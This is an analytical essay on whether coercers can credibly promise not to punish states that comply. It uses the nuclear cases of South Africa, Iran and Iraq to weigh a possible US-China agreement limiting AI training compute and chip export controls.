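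Iran had done what the deal required and still lost access to the funds. The American government had a serious reason for its decision, but that reason was unrelated to the detainees. Qatar held the money as a third party, but this did not help Iran because Qatar gave in to American pressure. Once Iran had released the detainees, it could not undo that step, while the United States could still take back what it had given. A state that destroys chips in return for later sanctions relief would be in a similar position.

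### South Africa's two disputes

The first case study in Pauly's book is apartheid South Africa, where a white minority government ruled a mostly Black population. From 1975 the United States pressed the country to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Many governments were also demanding an end to apartheid.

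South Africa had begun to explore nuclear explosives for mining, but in 1974 Prime Minister John Vorster redirected the research towards a weapon and approved a test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Ford administration stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor in 1975 and 1976, and refused to refund what South Africa had already paid. The dispute over the nuclear program soon became hard to tell apart from the dispute over apartheid. In June 1977 the IAEA's board voted to take away South Africa's seat. The IAEA deals with nuclear technology, but the resolution cited violations of the UN Charter by "the apartheid regime".

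That summer, Soviet satellites photographed the test site, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told President Carter. The American ambassador warned South Africa that a test, or any further step towards a bomb, would have the most serious consequences for relations and might bring the matter before the UN Security Council. The Americans also showed the foreign minister, Pik Botha, photographs of the site. South Africa called off its test and pledged that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives, although its leaders did not mean to keep the pledge.

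Officials in Pretoria believed the American threats but did not think obeying would help. On 31 August 1977 the South African embassy in Washington reported that UN sanctions had become more likely, and judged that American policy towards white-ruled southern Africa had gained momentum that would be hard to stop even if the Carter administration changed its mind. Andre Buys, who later chaired a working group on nuclear strategy, remembered the choice as one between ending the programme and building weapons: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

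In November the Security Council imposed an arms embargo. South Africa approved plans to produce weapons in April 1978, finished its first device by the end of 1979, and in December 1982 had a bomb that an aircraft could deliver.

### Reagan's attempt to separate them

Ronald Reagan wanted better relations with South Africa. When he met Pik Botha in May 1981, he made clear that he would not insist on majority rule, which removed one of the two demands. But he also gave up most of the nuclear demand. His administration arranged fuel for a South African power station, and in return Botha promised only that his country would not test a bomb without first consulting the United States. If Reagan had instead offered relief in exchange for joining the NPT, the result would have shown whether separating the demands worked.

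Congress then linked the demands again. Both houses passed sanctions bills in the summer of 1985, the Senate by 80 votes to 12. Reagan tried to prevent a final law by issuing an executive order that banned nuclear exports to South Africa, but in 1986 Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over his veto. The act banned nuclear trade until South Africa joined the NPT, and listed this ban among its measures against apartheid. When Pik Botha showed some interest in joining the NPT that year, an American envoy told him that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform.

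Pauly cites an estimate that the financial sanctions cost South Africa between $15 billion and $27 billion. The economy grew by about 1.6 per cent a year from 1975 to 1991, while the population grew by 3 per cent a year. In September 1985 a cabinet committee reviewed the nuclear programme with these pressures in mind. It dropped plans to make plutonium, but kept the target of seven weapons and approved 36 million rand for facilities, more than three times the programme's annual budget in the early 1980s.

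F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and decided to meet both demands. He ordered the secret dismantling of the weapons in November and announced political reforms the following February. When he complained to President George H. W. Bush in September 1990 that the sanctions were still in place, Bush pointed to five conditions in the 1986 act, which included freeing all political prisoners and ending the state of emergency. None of the five mentioned nuclear weapons, so joining the NPT could not have ended the main sanctions by itself. South Africa met the last of the conditions by June 1991 and signed the NPT on 8 July. Bush lifted the sanctions two days later.

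De Klerk waited until March 1993 to admit that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs, because officials had feared that the country would be treated like Iraq if it confessed.

### Would separate demands have worked?

Pauly argues that South Africa refused to join the NPT for so long because its leaders expected sanctions either way. But South Africa might also have wanted a bomb regardless of sanctions, because Cuban troops had arrived in neighbouring Angola with Soviet support and it had no powerful ally to protect it. Even after Reagan set aside demands for political reform in 1981, Botha refused to sign because he thought uncertainty about a South African bomb helped to deter enemies.

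Some of the best quotations come from officials looking back years later. People who had wanted nuclear weapons had an obvious reason to say that foreign pressure left them no choice. The embassy's 1977 report is more convincing because its author was advising the government at the time. But when South Africa negotiated with the IAEA in the 1980s, its officials deliberately dragged out the talks, partly because inspectors would have discovered where it had bought its equipment.

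Pauly accepts that better assurances did not cause the final disarmament. De Klerk's government expected to lose power and did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a Black majority government. The case shows that entangled sanctions gave South Africa less reason to join the NPT, but not that separate ones would have been enough. Separating them would also have been morally troubling, since the United States would have had to offer sanctions relief to a brutally racist government in return for nuclear inspections.

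### American chip controls since 2022

A Chinese official considering a compute limit would want to know whether accepting it would end American controls on AI chips. That depends on the purpose of the controls, which has changed several times.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, introduced the first broad controls in October 2022. They were meant to keep China from acquiring chips and supercomputer parts that could help modernise its armed forces, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. To close loopholes, BIS extended them a year later to less powerful chips, more chipmaking equipment and more countries.

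Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the policy as a "high fence around a small yard". *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) explains this as cutting off advanced technology with military uses while allowing most other trade. Steinfeld (2025) describes a broader aim of slowing Chinese development in AI, quantum computing and other technology relevant to advanced weapons. China could satisfy the narrower aim by keeping AI out of its military, if anyone could verify that, but the broader aim conflicts with its whole AI industry.

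In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises the rule's stated aims as keeping advanced AI away from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

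The new administration was more willing to sell. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume some AI chip sales to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). In December it approved sales of Nvidia's more capable H200. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). Applicants had to meet conditions on non-military use, and a laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States.

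Officials were also using the controls in trade talks. During negotiations with China, they suspended for a year a rule that would have extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on American restricted lists (K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025)). According to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), by the end of 2025 the administration was avoiding new export controls or sanctions in response to Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting the trade truce. Export controls were therefore both a possible punishment for spying and a measure withheld to preserve a truce on trade.

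The controls tightened again in 2026. In May, BIS issued guidance that companies needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirement dated from 2023. The November rule on overseas data centres then required suppliers to get a licence if a data centre would provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad.

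BIS said it was preventing companies from getting round existing restrictions. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* gives a more political explanation: the administration wanted to calm public anger over Nvidia's sales to firms suspected of diverting chips to China, without antagonising Beijing too much before the Shenzhen meeting.

BIS also said that renting this computing power to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the 2023 rule did not clearly prohibit the rentals and many companies had thought they were lawful. This is a bad precedent for anyone deciding whether to declare past chip use, because the exporting government may later decide that the use was an offence.

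### What a compute agreement would settle

If China accepted a compute limit and complied with it, but nothing else changed, Washington would still have reason to keep the controls for some of their purposes.

| Purpose of the controls | Would a compute limit satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Slowing China's military modernisation | Partly. China would train fewer large models, but its armed forces could still use permitted chips and existing models |
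| Preserving an American lead in AI | Not if both countries accepted equal limits |
| Keeping advanced AI from malicious actors | Partly. A register would help track chips, but would not stop people misusing existing models |
| Stopping circumvention | Only if the agreement also allowed the trade that people now hide |
| Raising revenue | No, although this purpose favours selling chips |
| Gaining leverage in trade talks | No |

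The American lead is probably the hardest demand to reconcile with an agreement. In the essay that proposed pacing AI development, Dario Amodei urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains how the two positions fit together. People who fear that AI systems may soon build their own successors may want the United States to slow down, but only if China does too. They therefore favour strict chip controls. Rhodium Group estimates that strong enforcement would raise the American advantage in total computing power from six times China's to twelve times in 2027. An official who cared mainly about the lead would be reluctant to give up that gain in return for China's signature.

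A limit on compute would also leave other disputes unresolved. Americans accuse Chinese firms of improper distillation, which means using one company's AI model to train another without permission, and Congress has considered penalties for it. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a movement towards banning Chinese models from American government systems and companies. The MIRI draft's presumption that members may buy chips from one another would help, but it could still allow a member to refuse a licence because of distillation or hacking.

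### Threatening trade to win a pacing deal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (6 October 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They say the United States should be prepared to threaten "trade throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

The United States would find it difficult to give China a believable promise alongside this threat. The two countries already restrict each other's trade over many other issues, so China might expect severe restrictions even if it agreed to pace its AI development. The United States could make its promise more believable by reserving particular restrictions for this demand and saying when they would end.

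The promise would also have to define the demand. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what pacing means or how to implement it. A promise of normal trade for as long as China "paces" is unreliable if American officials can redefine the word.

The promise would probably have to cover chip controls as well. If both countries slowed their training while the United States kept refusing to sell China advanced chips, China could remain in second place, an outcome Goldstein and Salib expect it to reject. Lifting some controls in return for a verified compute limit would be a more believable offer of equality than a promise about soybeans.

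China can also retaliate. It restricts exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. GZERO Media reports that Trump backed down after Chinese retaliation in the 2025 trade war, so Beijing may doubt that he would carry out a new threat. But Pauly expects promises between equals to be more believable, because each side can punish the other for cheating. China's control of rare earths may therefore weaken the American threat but make Beijing more confident that Washington would keep its side of a deal.

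The United States might not need a threat. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. If American companies delayed releasing models, Chinese developers would have less to learn from. The article concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat without an agreement and still keep its lead, although limits on American compute would reduce that lead. These estimates are uncertain, but slowing down alone for a few months would not require persuading China of anything.

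### How China received the pacing proposal

Chinese officials and state media treated the September pacing proposal and the chip controls as parts of the same policy. A column in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as part of a plan for a quiet cold war over AI, according to The Insider, a Russian news site summarising The Washington Post. The column called the American companies hypocritical and short-sighted. It said they wanted to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and control over the rules, and to exclude China from governing the technology.

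China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article in a magazine run by the country's internet regulator on the same weekend as Amodei's essay. He wrote that some countries were using national security as a cover for restricting others' access to advanced technology, and complained about chip controls under both Biden and Trump. The Insider presents the article as a direct response to the pacing proposal. That seems doubtful, since the two pieces came out so close together and the passages The Insider reports are about export controls. Still, those passages suggest that a senior security official would be suspicious of any American request for restraint.

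These public statements don't show what Chinese leaders would accept in private. The government agreed to the AI dialogue with the United States less than two weeks later. Before Xi's visit to Washington that month, Beijing's clearest request was for looser export controls, according to *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China* on Tech Trenches, a commentator's blog. But China had also told its companies to pause orders for the H200, so access to older chips may be a smaller concession than American officials think, especially if China doubts the access will last.

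### The case for linking issues

Separating demands can make bargains harder to reach. Before the September meeting, Washington reportedly wanted help against AI-directed cyberattacks and an end to distillation, while Beijing wanted chips. Each had little to offer in return on its own main issue but could offer something on the other's main issue. In their trade truce, China had similarly guaranteed rare earth supplies in return for lower American tariffs.

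Linking demands can also win bigger concessions. Suppose a country would lose 100 from a penalty, 30 from limiting compute and 60 from ending distillation. If it can escape the penalty only by doing both, it should do both, because losing 90 is better than losing 100. If the coercer instead splits the penalty into two of 50, one for each demand, the country will limit its compute but continue distilling.

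But if the country would lose 80 by ending distillation, it would lose 110 by meeting both demands and should refuse. With separate penalties, the coercer would still get the compute limit. Linking demands therefore works best when the target would lose less by meeting all of them than by taking the penalty, and believes that meeting them will end the penalty.

South Africa gives some support to both sides. It built six bombs while facing linked demands, but it eventually met all of them, and the sanctions then ended. The five conditions in the 1986 act helped at that point, because De Klerk knew from them what he had to do. China has no such list, and its disputes with the United States range from soybeans to spying. GZERO Media expected Congress to add further chip controls to a defence bill.

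The two countries can also agree on AI issues separately. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts, even though the chip controls were still in place. That commitment probably didn't require either side to give up much. A compute limit would require them to give up far more, so China might reasonably insist on concessions on other issues.

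Negotiators can include those concessions without using one penalty for every dispute. In one agreement, the United States could offer chip licences in return for a compute limit, and lower tariffs in return for rare earths. It would lose some leverage, because it could no longer threaten to withdraw the licences over hacking. But if it kept that option, China would have to worry about losing its chips in every later dispute, even if it complied fully with the compute limit.

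## Punishment by actors who did not make the promise

Suppose the United States does tie chip licences to the compute limit alone, and intends to keep its word. China still has to consider who else could impose the same penalty or a similar one. The president who signs the agreement will leave office, Congress can pass its own sanctions, and allies with their own export controls have made no such promise.

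Pauly describes this as losing control of a coalition. In one of his examples, from 1757, a British garrison of 2,300 men at Fort William Henry, in North America, surrendered to the French general Montcalm on terms that let them retreat to another fort. Montcalm's Native allies had canoed hundreds of miles to fight for him, with plunder as their only pay, and felt the terms cheated them of it. Some attacked the retreating columns, causing dozens of casualties. Montcalm could not make his allies honour the terms, though he had not planned to deceive the British.

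### Partners and spoilers

Coercers recruit allies to make their threats more believable, but each ally has its own demands. Pauly ranks the coercers by how much they want from the target. Those who want less than the coercer who makes the promise are partners, since any deal that satisfies that coercer will also satisfy them. Those who want more are potential spoilers, who may punish the target even after it complies.

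For example, the White House might ask a rival to cut its training compute by half. An ally that would accept a 30 per cent cut is a partner, and a bloc in Congress that wants 80 per cent is a potential spoiler. If the White House raised its demand to 80 per cent, the bloc would become a partner, but the rival would have to give up far more and might refuse.

A coercer can also buy off spoilers or keep them out of the talks. Both take effort, so doing either is some evidence that the coercer is sincere, as is separating its demands. Pauly adds that spoilers find it easier to prevent a bargain than to undo one, but the Iranian case suggests that a determined president can undo one fairly easily.

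### Iran stops some of its work in 2003

In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment can produce reactor fuel or, if taken further, material for a bomb. Iran has always said that its programme is peaceful.

The United States invaded Iraq, Iran's neighbour, in March 2003. That autumn Iran publicly agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment and accept closer inspections. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had also secretly halted its organised work on nuclear weapons that autumn. The Europeans offered talks and access to technology, but could not promise that the United States would leave Iran alone.

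Pauly argues that targets always need some assurance before they concede. Iran's secret halt counts against a strong version of this claim, because it came without any promise from the government Iran most feared.

Even a small reduction in the risk of punishment can be worth a concession if the threatened punishment is severe enough. Stopping in secret lowered that risk without a promise from anyone, because it left less for foreign spies to find.

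A secret concession is of limited use to the coercer. Nobody could verify Iran's secret halt at the time, and the IAEA later found that some related research had continued after 2003. Iran ended its public suspension in stages from August 2005. A government threatened over its AI programme might similarly shelve its riskiest training runs in secret, but that would not produce the register of chips that an agreement needs.

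### The 2015 deal and the review by Congress

The UN, the United States and the European Union then imposed much heavier sanctions. In November 2013 Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) reached an interim deal in which Iran accepted some limits on its nuclear programme in return for some sanctions relief. This let each side see whether the other kept its word before risking more. In July 2015 they agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), under which Iran would cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98 per cent, keep enrichment far below the level needed for a weapon, and admit inspectors.

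The United States agreed to lift the sanctions that punished foreign companies over Iran's nuclear programme, but kept those imposed over terrorism, human rights and missiles. Separating the penalties this way only partly worked, because many European banks stayed away from Iran for fear of breaching the remaining sanctions.

Congress was the most obvious threat to a nuclear deal with Iran. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Two months later, Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA), which requires the president to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran for review and forbids relief from statutory sanctions during the review. Congress can also pass a resolution of disapproval, subject to the president's veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran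 Agreement* explains that such a resolution would not invalidate the agreement, but would stop the president from providing that relief.

INARA also limited the danger from Congress by setting a deadline for its review, which lasted 60 days in 2015. That September, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution of disapproval, two fewer than needed. Once the review period ended, President Obama could waive sanctions under powers from earlier laws, but the review did not restrain the next president.

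Pauly (2024) argues in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* that the Iranian case shows assurance working. The deal fits his theory, but it is hard to say how much the assurance contributed, because several other things had changed since 2003. The sanctions hurt more, the United States had stopped insisting that Iran give up enrichment entirely, and Iranian voters had elected a president who promised to get sanctions lifted.

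### The American withdrawal in 2018

President Trump withdrew from the JCPOA on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. He objected that some limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. In effect, he combined the nuclear and non-nuclear demands that Obama had kept separate.

By 5 November the Treasury had restored all the sanctions, according to Legis1, and had listed more than 700 people, companies, aircraft and ships. The Biden administration kept these sanctions and added hundreds of listings while it tried to negotiate its own deal, so Iran got no relief from a second change of president.

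The other five powers stayed in the deal. Pauly suggests that partners who keep their word can reduce the harm when one coercer breaks a promise, but here they made little difference. The United States threatened to punish foreign companies that traded with Iran, so the French oil company Total and many others left. European governments set up a company, Instex, to handle payments, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it. The Europeans could keep their own promise but could not make up for the loss of access to American markets and banks.

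Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them. This was easier because it had kept its unused centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in storage. By 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

### War and a failed truce, 2025–2026

Trump opened new talks with Iran in 2025. On 13 June, two days before the next round, Israel attacked Iran. The United States also bombed Iran's nuclear sites on 22 June. In September, Britain, France and Germany, which had been partners in the deal in 2018, restored the UN sanctions that the JCPOA had lifted, citing Iran's breaches.

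The United States and Iran were talking again by February 2026. Iran was considering sending half of its highly enriched uranium abroad and diluting the rest, according to Reuters' *Trump curiosity, Araqchi defiance shape Thursday's US-Iran nuclear talks narrative*. On 26 February Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, reported "significant progress" and said technical talks would follow the next week (KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026)). On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

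The United States took part in this attack from the start, so losing control of an ally can't explain it. The United States also hadn't broken a promise to a state that had complied, since there was no deal yet and Iranian state television had just rejected sending uranium abroad. But an Iranian official would now have good reason to see negotiation itself as dangerous.

After a ceasefire in April, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium and could immediately sell oil freely. The memorandum waived sanctions but did not permanently end them. Steptoe's *US Provides Temporary Iran Sanctions Relief with the Potential for More* describes a further offer to end all American sanctions and the UN and IAEA resolutions against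 Iran in a final agreement.

The president could not deliver all of this himself. Gibson Dunn's *US-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) warned businesses that some promises would need action by Congress. The law firm also listed governments and organizations that had not signed, including the European Union, Britain, the UN Security Council and the Financial Action Task Force, an international anti-money-laundering body that has blacklisted Iran.

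The administration sent the memorandum to Congress on 18 June, which under INARA should have delayed relief for 30 days, according to FDD (2026), a think tank critical of the deal. But the Treasury issued a licence for Iranian oil on 21 June (Just Security's *Expert Q&A*). Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress* (2026) had reported that Republican leaders were coming to see the memorandum as an agreement to negotiate that fell outside INARA's scope. Misztal disagreed in *Uncertifiable and Illegal, but Probably Unstoppable* (2026). Iran got relief much faster than in 2015, but the legal basis was weaker.

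In the end, the administration itself withdrew the relief. On 7 July, it accused Iran of attacking commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, revoked the licence it had issued 16 days earlier, and launched new strikes. Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026) reported that each government said the other had violated the memorandum first. The Media Line's *US-Iran Deal Unravels as Missiles and Sanctions Return* traces the collapse to the two governments' failure to settle who controlled passage through the strait. If Iran did attack the ships, the United States could reasonably say that it was punishing a breach.

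In early November, after his party did badly in the midterm elections, Trump suggested that diplomacy could still avert more fighting (Salem 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). On 1 December he said, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer" (Business Standard, *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war*). Three days later Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, complained that those who claimed to favour dialogue had "attacked us three times" during talks, but said Iran was still willing to negotiate. That day, Vice President Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials to make sure both were giving Iran the same message (Hindustan Times 2026, *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials as US seeks unified message*).

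Iran now proposes that the United States act first by lifting the blockade and oil sanctions and releasing at least $12 billion in frozen assets, according to Profile's *Переговоры США и Ирана зашли в тупик из-за споров об уране* (2026). Iran would reopen the strait a day later, or perhaps within hours, and then discuss its nuclear programme. A government that expects punishment whatever it does has good reason to insist that the other side act first.

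### How firmly a promise binds a later government

The JCPOA and the 2026 memorandum were both political pledges, the weakest form of promise an American president can make. Stronger forms need more people to agree.

| Form | Who must agree | How a later US government could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Political pledge | The president | The president drops it |
| Executive agreement | The president, sometimes with approval from Congress | The president withdraws under its terms, or Congress passes a conflicting law |
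| Ratified treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | The president gives notice and leaves, or Congress overrides it in domestic law |
| Statute | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | Congress repeals it, or the president uses a waiver or another legal power |

An executive agreement can bind the United States under international law, unlike a political pledge. A treaty adds the Senate's support, but it is easier to leave than to join. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, and Trump left a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, both without asking the Senate for permission. A notice period in a compute treaty would at least give a party some time to prepare, if it still had its chips.

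A statute restrains a president more firmly, and Congress has often used statutes to keep penalties in place, as in 2017, when it restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia. Congress could also use a statute to protect a promise, by forbidding sanctions based on what a chip register reveals. The law would also have to restrict the emergency powers that presidents use to impose sanctions without a new vote. A later Congress could still repeal it.

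Stronger forms of the promise may be unavailable. Obama would have needed 67 senators to ratify the JCPOA as a treaty, and only 42 voted to protect it from the resolution of disapproval. Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, notes that states without nuclear weapons asked the nuclear powers to pledge not to attack them with such weapons, but the pledges they received were not always as strong as they wanted.

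China's government has fewer independent centres of power that could undermine a deal than the United States has. A committee of its legislature ratifies important treaties, but the Communist Party controls it, and no Chinese court would enforce a treaty against the party's leaders. Xi Jinping has had no limit on his terms as president since 2018. If he wants to keep his promise, it may therefore last longer than an American president's, but nobody in China could force him to keep it.

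Hong Kong is a discouraging precedent. China promised Britain in a 1984 treaty that the territory's system would remain unchanged for 50 years after the handover in 1997. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the treaty a historical document without practical significance, and in 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on the territory. In autocracies, too, a new leader can break a predecessor's promise. Boris Yeltsin promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, and Vladimir Putin broke that promise 20 years later.

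Chinese penalties can also be hard to identify. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system, Chinese tour groups stopped visiting, and Chinese officials closed dozens of supermarkets owned by Lotte, the South Korean company that had provided the land, citing fire safety. A promise not to punish is difficult to check if a government can punish without admitting it.

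Washington's ability to retaliate, by withholding chips or resuming its own training, would probably bind Beijing most firmly. Washington would lose some of that ability if its concessions were hard to reverse.

### Who else could punish a party to a compute agreement

If the United States and China signed a compute agreement, several other actors could still penalise one of them, or a smaller party, without breaking any promise.

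| Actor | What it could do |
|---|---|
| The US Congress | Pass sanctions or forbid chip licences |
| The Netherlands | Refuse licences for ASML's lithography machines |
| Japan | Refuse licences for other chipmaking equipment |
| Taiwan and South Korea | Restrict exports of processors and memory chips |
| A hostile neighbour | Sabotage or bomb a declared data centre |

A chipmaker needs equipment from several of these countries, so one refusal can stop production. American export rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology, which often lets the United States block a Dutch or Japanese sale. But the United States can't order the Dutch government to approve a sale, so an American promise to stop blocking sales doesn't guarantee that China will receive the machines.

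Outsiders may also struggle to tell who made a decision. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block management decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which left carmakers short of basic chips. The Dutch government said it had acted on its own, but court documents showed that American officials had earlier pressed for the removal of the company's Chinese chief executive. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably suspect the United States of using an ally to get around its own promise.

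### How the risks add up

A participant cares about the chance that anyone at all will punish it after it complies. If three actors decide independently, that chance is

q = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃).

Suppose a later president has a 10 per cent chance of punishing the participant, Congress has a 20 per cent chance, and a country that supplies chipmaking equipment has a 15 per cent chance. The chance that none of them punishes the participant is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85, or about 61 per cent, so q is about 39 per cent even if the president who made the promise is certain to keep it.

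If a new law cuts the risk from Congress to 5 per cent, q falls to about 27 per cent, which could change the participant's decision. In the earlier example where punishment hurts more after compliance, the government would comply only if q were at most one third, so it would refuse at 39 per cent and comply at 27 per cent.

Small risks also add up as coalitions grow. If ten actors each independently have a 5 per cent chance of punishing, q is about 40 per cent.

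The calculation changes if the actors' decisions are linked. Congress and an ally might both react to the same spying scandal, or an ally might follow Washington. The table compares three actors who act independently with three who act together as often as their separate chances of acting (10, 20 and 15 per cent) allow.

| | Chance that at least one punishes | Chance that all three punish |
|---|---|---|
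| Acting independently | 39% | 0.3% |
| Acting together as often as possible | 20% | 10% |

If a single punishment would do all the damage, as when one supplier's refusal halts production, the participant is better off when the actors move together than when they decide independently. If each punishment adds the same further loss, the expected loss is the same either way, but the worst outcome is far more likely when the actors move together. A government that mainly fears losing everything at once may then prefer independent actors, even though at least one of them is more likely to punish it.

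The effect of an American promise also depends on why allies act together with Washington. If they follow its lead in imposing and lifting penalties, a credible American promise lowers the risk of punishment by the allies as well. If they are all reacting to the same scandal, Washington may be unable to restrain its allies and may want to punish the participant itself.

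## When disclosure gives others grounds or means to punish

A government can sincerely promise not to punish and then change its mind when it sees what the other side was hiding. If the United States promised not to penalise China for what its chip register revealed, it would be promising before it had read the register. American officials might expect a few thousand smuggled chips and find several hundred thousand. Pauly calls this losing control of oneself, and it means even an honest coercer can't be sure how it will behave later.

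Disclosure is harder to protect from punishment than compliance is. Other governments learn fairly little when a state stops a training run, but when it declares its chips, it gives them information it can never take back. The declaration may prove that the state broke export rules. It may also convince others that its AI programme is more advanced than they thought, so that they ask more of the state. The data centre addresses in the declaration would help anyone planning sabotage, including governments that never promised not to punish.

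### The cheater's dilemma

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how Iraq's leaders faced this problem between 1991 and 2003, when they had to decide how much to reveal about their nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Each new revelation made other governments less likely to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place.

She also thinks Iraq's leaders had trouble controlling their own officials. In Pauly's summary of her argument, subordinates feared that a new disclosure would anger Saddam Hussein even if he had authorised it. Pauly thinks her argument blames Iraqi mismanagement too much, because foreign governments also gave Iraq good reason to fear confessing.

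Both problems could affect a chip register. The officials and traders who know where the smuggled chips are may be the people who bought them. Even if a government decided to declare everything, it could receive incomplete lists from people trying to protect themselves.

### Iraq after 1991

Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and a secret uranium enrichment programme that IAEA inspectors had failed to detect. That April, the UN Security Council banned these weapons and made lifting sanctions depend on Iraq's cooperation with inspectors. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest.

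Saddam at first wanted to restart the uranium programme, but he soon changed his mind and had the weapons destroyed in secret, along with many of the records. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already." Tariq Aziz, a senior minister, thought that admitting to banned weapons would give the United States an excuse to attack.

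Iraq then confessed piece by piece. It admitted to a planned centrifuge plant at Al-Furat and a weapons research site at Al-Atheer when inspectors produced evidence of them. Officials continued to hide what they thought inspectors would not discover. At Rashdiya, workers stripped a centrifuge laboratory down to its frame, removed the topsoil and built a replica that carried no traces of enriched uranium. American officials called this behaviour "cheat and retreat".

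Destroying the records was a serious mistake, because Iraq could not later prove that it had destroyed the weapons. A state that quietly scrapped its smuggled chips before joining a compute agreement might have the same problem. The manufacturer would still have its sales records, and inspectors would want to know where the chips had gone.

In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, hoping that sanctions would end at once, but they didn't. France and Russia wanted to reward partial compliance with partial relief, but the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first.

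On 7 August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and told inspectors and American intelligence what he knew. A month earlier Iraq had admitted to a biological weapons programme but denied putting the agents into weapons. Kamil revealed that it had done so. Within a week Iraqi officials listed the programmes he knew about, and Iraq then admitted to all of them. To blame the cover-up on Kamil, officials locked boxes of documents in a henhouse on his chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there.

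The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been a genuine attempt to come clean. At the time, however, the bombs, missile warheads and spray tanks surprised the UN, and Western governments decided that Iraq was good at hiding weapons and confessed only when caught. They were right about its past behaviour, but by then it had no weapons left to hide. Iraqi officials made matters worse by acting as if they still had secrets even after Saddam ordered full cooperation that August, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's summary of a talk by Braut-Hegghammer.

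Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in August 1998. Shortly before a break with them that year, Saddam told his advisers, "We have nothing; not even one screw." He let inspectors return in 2002, but the United States invaded the following March.

### Would a full confession have helped Iraq?

The recordings show that Iraq's leaders were afraid to confess, but not that a full confession would have failed. Pauly accepts that for a short time after the war Saddam also avoided confessing because he wanted to keep the option of rebuilding his programmes.

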